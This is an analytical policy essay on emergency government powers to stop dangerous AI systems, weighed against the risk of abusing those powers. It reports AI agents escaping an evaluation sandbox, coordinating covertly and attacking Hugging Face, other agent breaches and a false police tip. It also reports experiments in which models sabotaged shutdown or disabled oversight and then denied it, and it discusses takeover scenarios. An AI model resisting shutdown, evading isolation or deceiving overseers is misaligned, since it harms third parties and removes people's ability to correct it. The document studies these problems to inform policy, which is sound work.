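# Speed of response to AI emergencies versus safeguards against abuse of emergency powers

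## The choice between acting fast and keeping power in check

Emergency powers over artificial intelligence would let a government act against a dangerous AI system faster than ordinary law allows. Several proposals for such powers appeared in the United States in 2026. A bill in the House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a system shut down. In November, the Governor of California published a recommendation, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), that the state have similar authority. But a government that can act quickly enough to stop a runaway system can also use that power against a political opponent before anyone can object.

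In the first scenario, security staff at an AI company notice on a Friday night that someone is copying the files of its most capable model to servers abroad. They call government officials, who believe them, but no statute lets anyone order the data center's operator to cut its outside connections. Cutting them would also disconnect other customers, so the operator's lawyers want an order first. The officials look for a judge and argue over which agency is in charge. By Saturday noon all the files have been copied, which no order can reverse.

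In the second, a president three weeks from an election announces that an AI system has escaped its developer's control. The evidence is classified. The president orders two companies to suspend their systems, both of which the opposition's campaign depends on. The companies sue, but the judge hesitates to second-guess a national-security decision. The government lifts the order after voting has ended.

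The officials in the first case had too little power, but a statute that would have helped them might read almost the same as the one that the president in the second case abused, which granted too much.

### Terms

An *emergency power* is legal authority for a government to do things in a crisis that it ordinarily may not do, or to skip steps it must ordinarily take. According to the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* (2022), nine out of ten countries have a constitution that specifies who may declare an emergency, when they may do so, and what new powers follow. The United States is an exception. Its presidents claim some emergency authority from the Constitution's general grant of executive power and get much of the rest from statutes.

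Those statutes are a form of *pre-delegated authority*, meaning power that a legislature or chief executive grants before a crisis so that a named official can act without asking again. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* compares the nearly 150 statutory powers that a national emergency may open to the president to tools in a vault. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president holds a key that Congress can take back, and the lock runs on a timer. The Act regulates the key but largely doesn't address which tools belong in the vault. Gene Healy, in testimony with the same title, counted over 130 powers and said that most require little more than the president's signature on a declaration.

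A *trigger* is the condition that must be met before an official may use an emergency power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) offers a worked example. Under the July 2026 draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security must first determine, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The draft lists four kinds, all outside structured testing:

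- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

From here on, *loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its developer's or operator's intentions and they cannot promptly correct or stop it. Definitions vary, and the differences matter when a statute makes a power depend on them. A report from the research organization RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.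 The House draft sets a lower bar. It would cover a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions without permission, even if an engineer could switch it off a minute later.

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, often for a small fraction of what it cost to train.

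The last distinction is between two powers that officials might have once the trigger is met. *Stopping power* is authority to order that an AI system be slowed, suspended or shut down. *Directing power* is authority to take over an AI system or computing capacity, or to order what it is used for. The House draft lists only stopping actions: halting a model's output, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down. The company must also preserve the weights so that it can restart the model later. Directing power goes much further because it lets an official use the system as well as deny it to others. Stopping power can still be abused, though. The president in the second imagined case needed only to switch off an opponent's tools at the right moment.

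### The incidents at issue

Four kinds of incident dominate the discussion, and they call for different responses.

One kind of AI emergency is a system acting outside human control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company, under pressure from competitors, uses its new model to automate most of its own AI research. Progress accelerates until the staff can no longer follow the experiments, and within a few days to a few months the system far surpasses top human scientists. The safety team asks for a pause, and the company's leaders refuse. Wasil and colleagues want the government, within 48 hours of seeing the warning signs, to halt further development of the system, secure its weights and bring together AI and national-security experts. A milder real case came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and breached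 another company, Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch bill was introduced after that incident (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI Kill Switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

A second case is the theft of weights. Action is most useful early, because weights cannot be "unreleased", as Wasil and colleagues put it. Once a foreign government has a copy, an order to the original developer achieves little. Most of the measures they suggest come before the loss, such as locking down the data center that holds the weights or disrupting the suspected attacker's cyber operations. The House draft's list of covered incidents includes a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, but not theft by a person.

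An attacker may also use AI to run a cyberattack. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) imagines a foreign adversary striking the power grid, the financial system or water treatment. The response in that scenario reaches far beyond the AI system that did the damage, because it includes monitoring all network traffic and screening financial transactions by algorithm.

Finally, a developer may release a model's weights to the public and users may then discover that it is dangerous. In Wasil and colleagues' version, users get around the safeguards that engineers added against questions about biological weapons. By then the model runs on many people's machines, with no single operator to receive an order.

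*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term "kill switch" for any mechanism that lets an organization rapidly shut down a process it believes is contributing to ongoing harm. Such a mechanism may disconnect one chip or a whole data center, or block one network address or many. A narrow block might be enough to stop someone from misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped its test environment without the developer's knowledge may require several broad interventions at once, causing more disruption to uninvolved people.

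### The case for fast authority

People who want the executive to hold emergency authority over AI in advance rely on an argument with five premises, though few of them set it out in full:

1. Some AI incidents can do grave and lasting harm within hours.
2. In some of these, only a government can bring about the stop.
3. Legislatures and courts cannot authorize the stop in time.
4. Powers written in advance serve better than powers that officials improvise during the crisis.
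5. Safeguards can keep the danger of abuse below the danger that the power averts.

The first premise explains why the response is urgent, and the word "lasting" matters in it as much as "hours". A fast incident that engineers can fully repair is a weaker reason for unusual powers than a slower one that nobody can reverse.

Urgency alone does not require government involvement. If the company that runs a system can stop it and wants to, a legal duty to keep a working off switch might be enough. The second premise covers the remaining cases, such as a company that refuses to stop its system, a company that no longer can, or a system spread across the equipment of several firms that will not act without an order.

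The third premise is that asking a court or legislature for permission, as officials ordinarily would, takes too long, whether or not judges and legislators would decide well if they had a week. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of cutting the electricity to an escaped system, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so swiftly within the law. It adds that if private firms do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts.

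Even if all of that is true, a government might prefer to leave its laws unchanged and trust officials to find some legal basis when an emergency comes. Supporters of the fourth premise can reply that it is valuable to decide in calm conditions who acts, on what evidence and within what limits. Wasil and colleagues recommend formal plans with "triggers" for activating them, a clearer division of responsibility among agencies, and regular drills. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department improvised by using export controls to force the withdrawal of two Anthropic models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the view that this exposed enormous power without a coherent legal framework.

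The fifth premise matters most, because the other four could all be true and the power could still do more harm than good. Its defenders must show that notice, time limits, review and similar checks can keep the expected harm from misuse below the expected harm from the incidents that the power would stop. They need not show that nobody will ever misuse it, but they must also show that the checks still allow action as fast as the first three premises require.

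### The opposing argument

Opponents of emergency powers can accept that AI is dangerous and still argue that abuse of these powers could be a catastrophe as permanent as the ones the powers are meant to prevent. They also argue that control over AI makes such abuse easier to carry out and harder to undo.

Much of the reasoning comes from Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division. American courts have usually deferred to presidents who invoke an emergency, with some famous exceptions. In his account, the resulting powers stayed in bounds mostly because emergencies were rare and ended. AI may remove that limit, because it gives foreign adversaries a steady supply of new ways to attack, and a permanent threat can justify permanent powers. In the imagined cyberattack, the crisis passes in 48 hours but the surveillance stays in place for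 the next one. Rozenshtein gives three reasons why the constitutional system would permit this: the president acts before Congress can react, classification hides the details, and judges defer. The first reason is close to the third premise of the case for fast authority, since both depend on legislatures being slow. That slowness makes advance authority attractive in a real emergency, but it also protects an official who has invented one.

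AI can also make power easier to abuse once someone has it. A president who wants to misuse the federal bureaucracy has always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom stall or refuse. Rozenshtein expects AI systems to reduce that dependence by applying the president's preferences directly to decisions across the executive branch. The president's own systems might even determine what counts as an emergency. A group that could watch, persuade and administer with few human helpers, while denying its rivals comparable tools, might never face the kind of election, strike or mutiny that has ended other abuses. Opponents therefore consider abuse potentially permanent and worry most about directing power.

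Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that growing concern about catastrophic AI risk could itself make the use of emergency powers normal before any emergency occurs. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Such widespread fear can lead a legislature to prepare for a real danger, but it would also help an official convince the public of a false one.

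### Acting too late and acting without cause

One side fears acting too late, responding to a real emergency only after the harm is done or can no longer be contained. The other fears acting without cause, with officials using emergency powers when no emergency justifies them. Officials might do this by honest mistake, reading an ordinary software fault as an AI's escape, or on a *pretext*, a stated emergency that is not their real reason for using the power.

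The trade-off is simple when the only risk is an honest mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *L* the loss from failing to act if it is, and *A* the loss from acting if it is not. Leaving aside the harm done by a stop that turns out to be needed, acting has the lower expected loss when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *L*). If failing to act would be nine times as bad as acting needlessly, officials should act once the probability of a real emergency exceeds 10 percent. If acting needlessly would be nine times as bad as failing to act, they should wait until it exceeds 90 percent.

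Much of the disagreement is about what to count in *A*. People who expect a needless order to cause only a few days of lost service will want a sensitive trigger, while those who also count the chance that it helps a government entrench itself will want a much stricter one, and may doubt that any trigger is strict enough. The estimate of *p* is about as uncertain. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, and Wasil and colleagues suspect that scientists may not agree about the underlying risks until an emergency is dangerously close.

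Better evidence would reduce both errors if officials are honest. It helps much less against pretext, because an official who invents an emergency already knows that *p* is close to zero and tells everyone else that it is high. In that case, evidence helps only if it reaches someone independent of the official who can stop the order.

The two dangers also overlap. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that people who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems (ones whose goals differ from their users') to take power themselves. The plotters would have to trust the systems because they could not easily use other humans to control them. If that is right, abuse of emergency powers over AI carries some of the same danger that those powers are meant to prevent.

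## How fast AI incidents unfold

The first premise in the case for fast authority is that some AI incidents can do grave and lasting harm within hours. Even then, a quicker legal power helps only if the law was slowing the response. Someone has to notice the problem (detection), work out which system is responsible and who runs it (attribution), choose to stop it (decision) and carry out the stop (execution). A statute that lets an official issue orders sooner can shorten the decision, and it can shorten execution when a company that could stop a system will not do so without an order. It can speed up detection and attribution only if it also requires companies to monitor their systems and report what they see.

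American courts have already faced this problem with botnets, networks of hijacked computers. Investigators can get emergency orders against them, but Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that even when a judge rules quickly, it still takes time to detect the threat and find the machines that could be used to disrupt it. The botnet may keep causing harm during that time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

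In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. Agents running on those models were supposed to work separately in an isolated environment, but they got out, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' logs and messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

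Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Staff link it to the cybersecurity evaluation and advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and takes the service offline. |
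| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access without knowing who is behind the attack. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. |
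| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI at 12:03. Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents broke into Hugging Face and informs the company. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system in which a language model sorts security signals, and a combination of several signals exposed the intruders. OpenAI's first public statement (2026) also credited Hugging Face's staff and agents with detecting and stopping the attack. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems and seven days after Hugging Face shut them out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was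 inadequate. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which summarizes a talk OpenAI gave in August, reports that the agents went from a first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The defenders were slower, and about 58 hours passed between the agents' first success on Saturday morning and their last recorded action on Monday afternoon. Detection seems to have taken most of that time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, explains that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority, so the signals were never pieced together. Hugging Face has since changed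 its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The slowdown before Monday was partly luck. Many of the agents' runs had ended by Sunday morning, including those of every central coordinator that METR's investigators identified, and the investigators could not find out why.

Hugging Face could secure its own systems without knowing who was attacking them. But that did not stop the agents, which kept running at OpenAI and by July 19 had taken control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Stopping them at the source required someone to trace the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials they had found in their own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attacker had used them.

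A federal official with full power to order a stop throughout would have had nobody to send an order to on July 11. Hugging Face needed no order to defend its own servers. Once OpenAI's staff understood on July 19 that something was wrong, they voluntarily began stopping the runs, about five and a half hours after the alert. An order might have saved some of those hours, but only if the official had seen the same alert and understood it sooner.

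Shutting down the models then took days, even though one company owned them and wanted them off. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. It stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down one more version that it had missed. An official's order would not have helped engineers find that version earlier.

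By June 27, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI had detected suspicious activity and knew which evaluation it came from. It had the authority and the technical means to stop the run, but its on-call staff decided not to. A faster legal power would have mattered only if someone outside the company had known about the alert and judged it differently. OpenAI now plans to set out in advance which warning signs require escalation and who may pause or end a run, to give future on-call staff clearer instructions.

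Hugging Face did lose time because it lacked permission, though the permission it needed was from other AI companies. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran a model with openly available weights on their own computers and finished in hours work that they say would usually take days. Approving vetted defenders in advance would have avoided the initial delay. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to such a program.

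The case is better evidence for the "within hours" part of the premise than for the "grave and lasting" part. The agents copied private code and read internal data, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and it could replace its credentials and rebuild its servers. An equally fast intrusion into a hospital's systems might have killed people. The account of OpenAI's response comes mostly from OpenAI's own report, because METR's investigators did not examine how the company had handled the incident. According to their logs, the agents did lose access to Hugging Face on July 13.

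### Incidents that went unreported for months

In two other cases in 2026, the government had even less chance to respond. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

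In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. The police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

A power to stop an AI system within the hour would have gone unused in both cases, because no official knew there was anything to stop. The false tip was also complete the moment the agent sent it. An ordinary duty to monitor agents and report what they do could have given the authorities the information they lacked. Neither case caused the kind of damage the premise is about, but a worse incident could stay hidden just as long.

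### What was missing when nobody stopped a system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, looked for a pattern across a much larger set of cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near harms involving AI. Perez took the records up to May 2026, set aside 80 used to develop the method, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the remaining 1,400. Each model judged whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and what could have stopped it if nothing did. Perez settled their disagreements by rules fixed before the full set was resolved and decided the hardest cases personally.

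Of the 1,213 incidents in which AI was central, 972 (about 80 percent) involved no stop. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution: a company withdrawing its product, a platform cutting off service, an agency, or a court. Built-in technical cutoffs accounted for only 32.

The cases relevant to emergency powers are the 972 in which nobody stopped the system. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped it but did not, much as OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue on June 27. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable but required something that was missing, which Perez classified as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and as technology in 126. That split changes a great deal when Perez divides the 632 cases by type of harm and by how independently the system acted, so the totals alone may make the case for new legal powers look stronger than it is.

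| Cases where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| *By type of harm* | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| *By autonomy of the system* | | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
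| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Emergency powers over AI are mainly for agentic systems and physical harm, the two rows where a lack of authority was least often the problem. An order to stop a system does little unless someone has already built a way to stop it.

Authority was most often missing where the harm was economic, societal or informational, and some of those harms last long enough for ordinary procedures to address them. Perez's main example is COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used in bail and sentencing decisions even though researchers had documented its errors and racial skew. Its use went on for years, which gave a legislature time to act. Fake intimate images spread much faster, but Congress responded to them without an emergency power. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives a platform 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request, and the person depicted does not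 have to go to court first.

None of the study's three main questions covered how long a stop took, so it cannot show how many incidents became serious within hours. The "no stop" category also includes harms that were over before anyone could react, such as a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot. Incidents that someone halted quietly are also less likely to reach the database.

The coding is uncertain too. The two models agreed in about 80 percent of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. The large total for missing authority depends heavily on classifying deepfakes and other fabricated content as a legal gap, though a reader could reasonably blame the lack of reliable screening technology instead.

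The agentic row also includes few relevant cases. Its 30 technology gaps involved 15 vehicles and eight robots but only six software agents, and the data end before the Hugging Face break-in. The table gives reason to doubt that a lack of legal authority is the usual obstacle in an AI emergency, but it cannot show what the obstacle would be when hundreds of software agents escape.

### The arithmetic of stolen weights

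Theft of model weights is the clearest support for the premise, because the loss is permanent and the time available to respond is easy to calculate. Moving a file of *S* bytes over a connection that carries *B* bits per second takes at least 8*S*/*B* seconds. A model with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up one terabyte, or a trillion bytes. Transferring it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second.

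The first two of those times are short compared with OpenAI's response on July 19. If thieves had begun copying a one-terabyte model when the alert came and continued until responders began to act, they could have taken 25 copies at 10 gigabits per second, two and a half at 1 gigabit, or a quarter of one at 100 megabits. The company had the legal right to act throughout those hours, so the difference comes entirely from the speed of the connection.

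A company can limit in advance how fast a thief could copy its model's weights by capping the total traffic that may leave the machines where it stores them. For the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least 24 hours, the cap can be no higher than about 93 megabits per second. For 72 hours, the limit is about 31. The cap must cover all connections together, or a thief will open more of them.

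The cap can still only delay a theft. A thief who first compresses the weights to half their size needs half as long, and one who carries them out on a storage drive does not use the network at all. A thief could also stay far below the cap. At 1 megabit per second, copying the weights would take three months, and success would depend on whether anyone noticed the small flow of data.

Once a model has been copied, no order can recover the copy, and deletion is hard to enforce even against a company that obeys the law. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete models built with improperly obtained face data. Perez notes that the Commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had complied, because an outsider cannot readily confirm that every copy is gone. A foreign intelligence service that held a copy would not provide such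 a statement.

Stopping weight theft therefore requires action within hours, sometimes within minutes. If the connection is fast, an official who learns of the theft by telephone will usually be too late to stop it, whatever powers the official has. A rule requiring bandwidth caps and automatic disconnection is more effective, and a legislature or regulator can adopt it months ahead by the usual process. Emergency authority helps mainly in intermediate cases, when copying the weights will take most of a day and the company that controls the connection will not cut it without an order.

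### Reporting deadlines

If detection and disclosure are the slow stages, a legal deadline for reports can speed them up. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours once it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposed that developers notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency could then coordinate an emergency containment.

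All of these deadlines are longer than an intrusion that takes 13 hours or a copy that takes 13 minutes. California's general deadline makes sense for learning from an incident, but a report filed on the fifteenth day is too late to help a government stop an incident that lasted a weekend. The deadline also runs only from when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were responsible and told the public the next day, so even a 24-hour deadline counted from that discovery would have changed very little.

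If the deadline had run from the June 27 alert, a 24-hour rule would have required a report by June 28 and a 72-hour rule by June 30, both well before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11. The 15-day limit would have expired on July 12, during the attack. An agency that received a report at the end of June would have had more than ten days to ask questions, send experts and, if the company refused to pause the evaluation, go to a judge.

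So the definition of an incident may matter more than the number of hours. Ortega would have each developer write a "national security case", a structured argument that its system poses no national security risk, and report any event that weakens a claim in it. That definition includes near misses, and would plausibly include agents using an internal service to get around their isolation. However, the proposal covers only publicly released systems, and an internal research model drove most of the Hugging Face attack. Ortega acknowledges that developers could write such cases for internal models too.

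Engineers see odd behavior all the time, and an agency that receives a report of each instance may overlook the one that matters, as Hugging Face's security staff did with their own alerts. But a needless report does far less damage than a needless shutdown, so the threshold for early reports can be much lower than the threshold for ordering a shutdown.

### Which incidents need action within hours

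Three kinds of AI incident need a fast response. The first is a theft of model weights while the copying is still under way. The second is an intrusion spreading through systems whose failure can injure people, such as those of a hospital or a power grid. The third is an AI system outside its developer's control that is still gaining access to new machines or copying itself, because each hour gives responders more places to search. The Hugging Face attack fit the third description from July 11 to July 13, and again on July 19 inside OpenAI.

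Many other incidents leave more time. When a company has contained an escaped system and preserved the evidence, investigators can take days to work out what happened and decide whether the system may run again. Even for runaway automated research, Wasil and colleagues allow the government 48 hours. Biased scoring and similar harms continue for years. When the damage is already done, as with the false tip in Philadelphia or when a thief has finished copying a model's weights, a rapid order to the developer achieves nothing, although the government may urgently need to warn others.

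The premise is therefore true of a fairly small group of incidents, and in most of these, whoever is watching the system is best placed to act in the first hours. An official's power to act the same day matters when the harm is still spreading, someone has identified the source, and the people who could stop it refuse, disagree or want an order first.

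## Who is able to stop a running AI system

The second premise in the case for fast authority is that some dangerous AI incidents will end in time only if a government steps in. Testing this premise requires distinguishing legal authority, which is the right to order a stop or carry one out, from technical capacity, which is the practical means of stopping the system, such as a password, a switch or access to the machine. A regulator can have the authority without the means, while a cloud company can have the means but no right to use them against a customer who has broken no rule.

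Perez explains that when an AI agent sends an email, the model only produces a request, and a separate program that holds the account's credentials sends the message. Because that program is ordinary software, someone can stop it by revoking its credentials, closing its account or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes.

Instructions to the model are less dependable. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs so that they could finish a task, even when the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, and nobody knows how common such behavior is in ordinary use. Still, a stop that has to work needs controls outside the agent that do not depend on its cooperation, and several companies usually hold those controls.

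### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt a running agent.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's provider | The model produces nothing new | Instructions it has already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The company that deploys the agent | The program loses a tool, such as email | The program, which may retry, switch tools or find another route |
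| The program's server | The deploying company or its cloud operator | The program stops on that server | The model, which others can still use; someone may also restart the program elsewhere |
| The model's servers | The model's provider | The model stops answering requests | The program, including any tool calls under way |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | The model loses computing power | Chips already in use, because export controls cover buying them and not running them |
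| The power supply | The utility or the data center | The equipment at that site goes dark | Anything at other sites; the cut may also destroy logs that investigators need |

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not change. Perez counts that store as another place to intervene.

Engineers often design systems to survive the kind of interruption that an official might order. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* (2026) discusses a proposed British power to shut down data centers, which the government has not endorsed. Financial firms run their software in several regions so that it keeps working if one data center fails. If an order closes a British site, traffic may move to another region, backups may start and queued tasks may continue. The order could also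 take down unrelated trading or settlement systems in the same building. A narrower stop would spare them, but only if the operator already knows where the dangerous system runs, what credentials it holds and which other services depend on it.

Stopping an agent at any of the six places does not reverse what it has already done elsewhere, such as sending messages, making payments, placing orders or altering records. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants need days to recover even after the agent is stopped. Perez would therefore require a delay before some actions become final, for instance by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. Institutions would also keep copies of essential records where no agent can reach them.

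Existing law covers the six places unevenly. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to be able to stop it. None of those in force covers the servers on which a deployment runs, the processors or the power supply. The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems, but no public authority may press it. Korean law lets the head of any central agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but it does not specify which agency should act. The US House draft would apply its orders to the company that operates the AI, so it would not reach a separate company that supplies the computing.

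Giving more people authority to stop a system also gives impostors more opportunities. In one case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. The recipient of any emergency order therefore needs a way to verify who sent it and whether that person may demand the action, and the agent must have no control over the check.

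### When a stop needs a government

Of the 241 stops in Perez's incident data, companies carried out 110, and agencies and courts ordered 99. The data do not show how many of the 99 would have happened without an order. That number depends largely on who controlled each system and what they wanted.

A developer that is willing and able to stop its system can do so without an order. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

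The premise is strongest when the developer can stop but refuses. In the runaway-research scenario from Wasil and colleagues, the company keeps using its system partly because it fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it. Neither company can make the other stop, but a government can order both to. A company may comply even if it disagrees with the order, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two models under a US directive in June 2026. If the company defies the order, officials need someone else to carry it out, perhaps its cloud provider or electricity supplier. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues found no swift, lawful way for US officials to cut the power.

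Sometimes several firms must act together to stop an AI system because each controls only part of it. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organizations that register domain names faced a similar problem with the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. They worked together voluntarily to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", so one firm could have weakened the effort by leaving. A government order could keep every firm involved and legally protect those worried about cutting off customers.

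Under the EU's AI Act, the legal duty to act on a dangerous AI system can pass to a firm less able to stop it. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes over the original provider's legal duties for that system, even though the company that trained the model may still be running it. The Act also specifies whom each party must notify about a danger, but it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

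A developer may also be compromised, because an agent or an intruder controls its systems or because its evidence is unreliable. In some of the experiments that Perez reviews, models disabled their oversight mechanisms and then denied it. A government might then have to bypass the developer and act on the infrastructure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes containment measures for data centers, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. For accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, companies and governments would install automatic circuit breakers in advance, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. If a system deliberately resists, officials would escalate step by step, with authorization at the national security level.

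Only the escalating measures clearly need emergency authority, and they are also the most damaging. At the top of Gruetzemacher's scale, a government shuts down critical infrastructure and accepts catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Even a shutdown may not end the emergency, because a hostile system could leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when the power returns. The framework shows that the available measures are much less targeted when the developer cannot help, but it is a planning proposal and does not establish that they would work.

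A national order is most limited when a model's weights are public or held abroad, because nobody within the order's reach controls every copy. If the law allowed, officials could still tell domestic cloud companies not to run the model and domestic websites to stop distributing it, though none of the forty instruments in Perez's survey covers the sites where users download models. Officials could also block a foreign service at the border. China's 2023 rules on generative AI provide for technical measures against services from outside the mainland. These measures reduce access at home but leave the foreign copies running.

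A government's ability to enforce a shutdown depends on the hardware the model needs. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, note that officials must know where AI chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down. They judged that tracking chip shipments and restricting use at data centers faced no technical hurdles, while monitoring or restricting consumer computers lacked even working prototypes. A government therefore has far more control over a model that needs a domestic data center than over one that runs on a home computer. For data centers abroad, Gruetzemacher sees a choice between international coordination and violating another country's sovereignty, and a stronger domestic statute does not remove that choice.

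### What governments lacked, and what has changed

Wasil and colleagues examined the US government's readiness for AI emergencies in July 2024, and many of the gaps they found concerned people and routines. In their scenario, worried employees do not know whom in government to contact. The researchers recommended a hotline staffed by people who could recognize an AI emergency, auditors working inside AI companies, and a dedicated unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. They also noted that the National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk.

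A year later, the RAND report by Somani and colleagues found that governments and companies still had no common framework for analyzing loss of control. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Firewalls and malware detection might not be enough to contain a system, and containment could fail altogether if the system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

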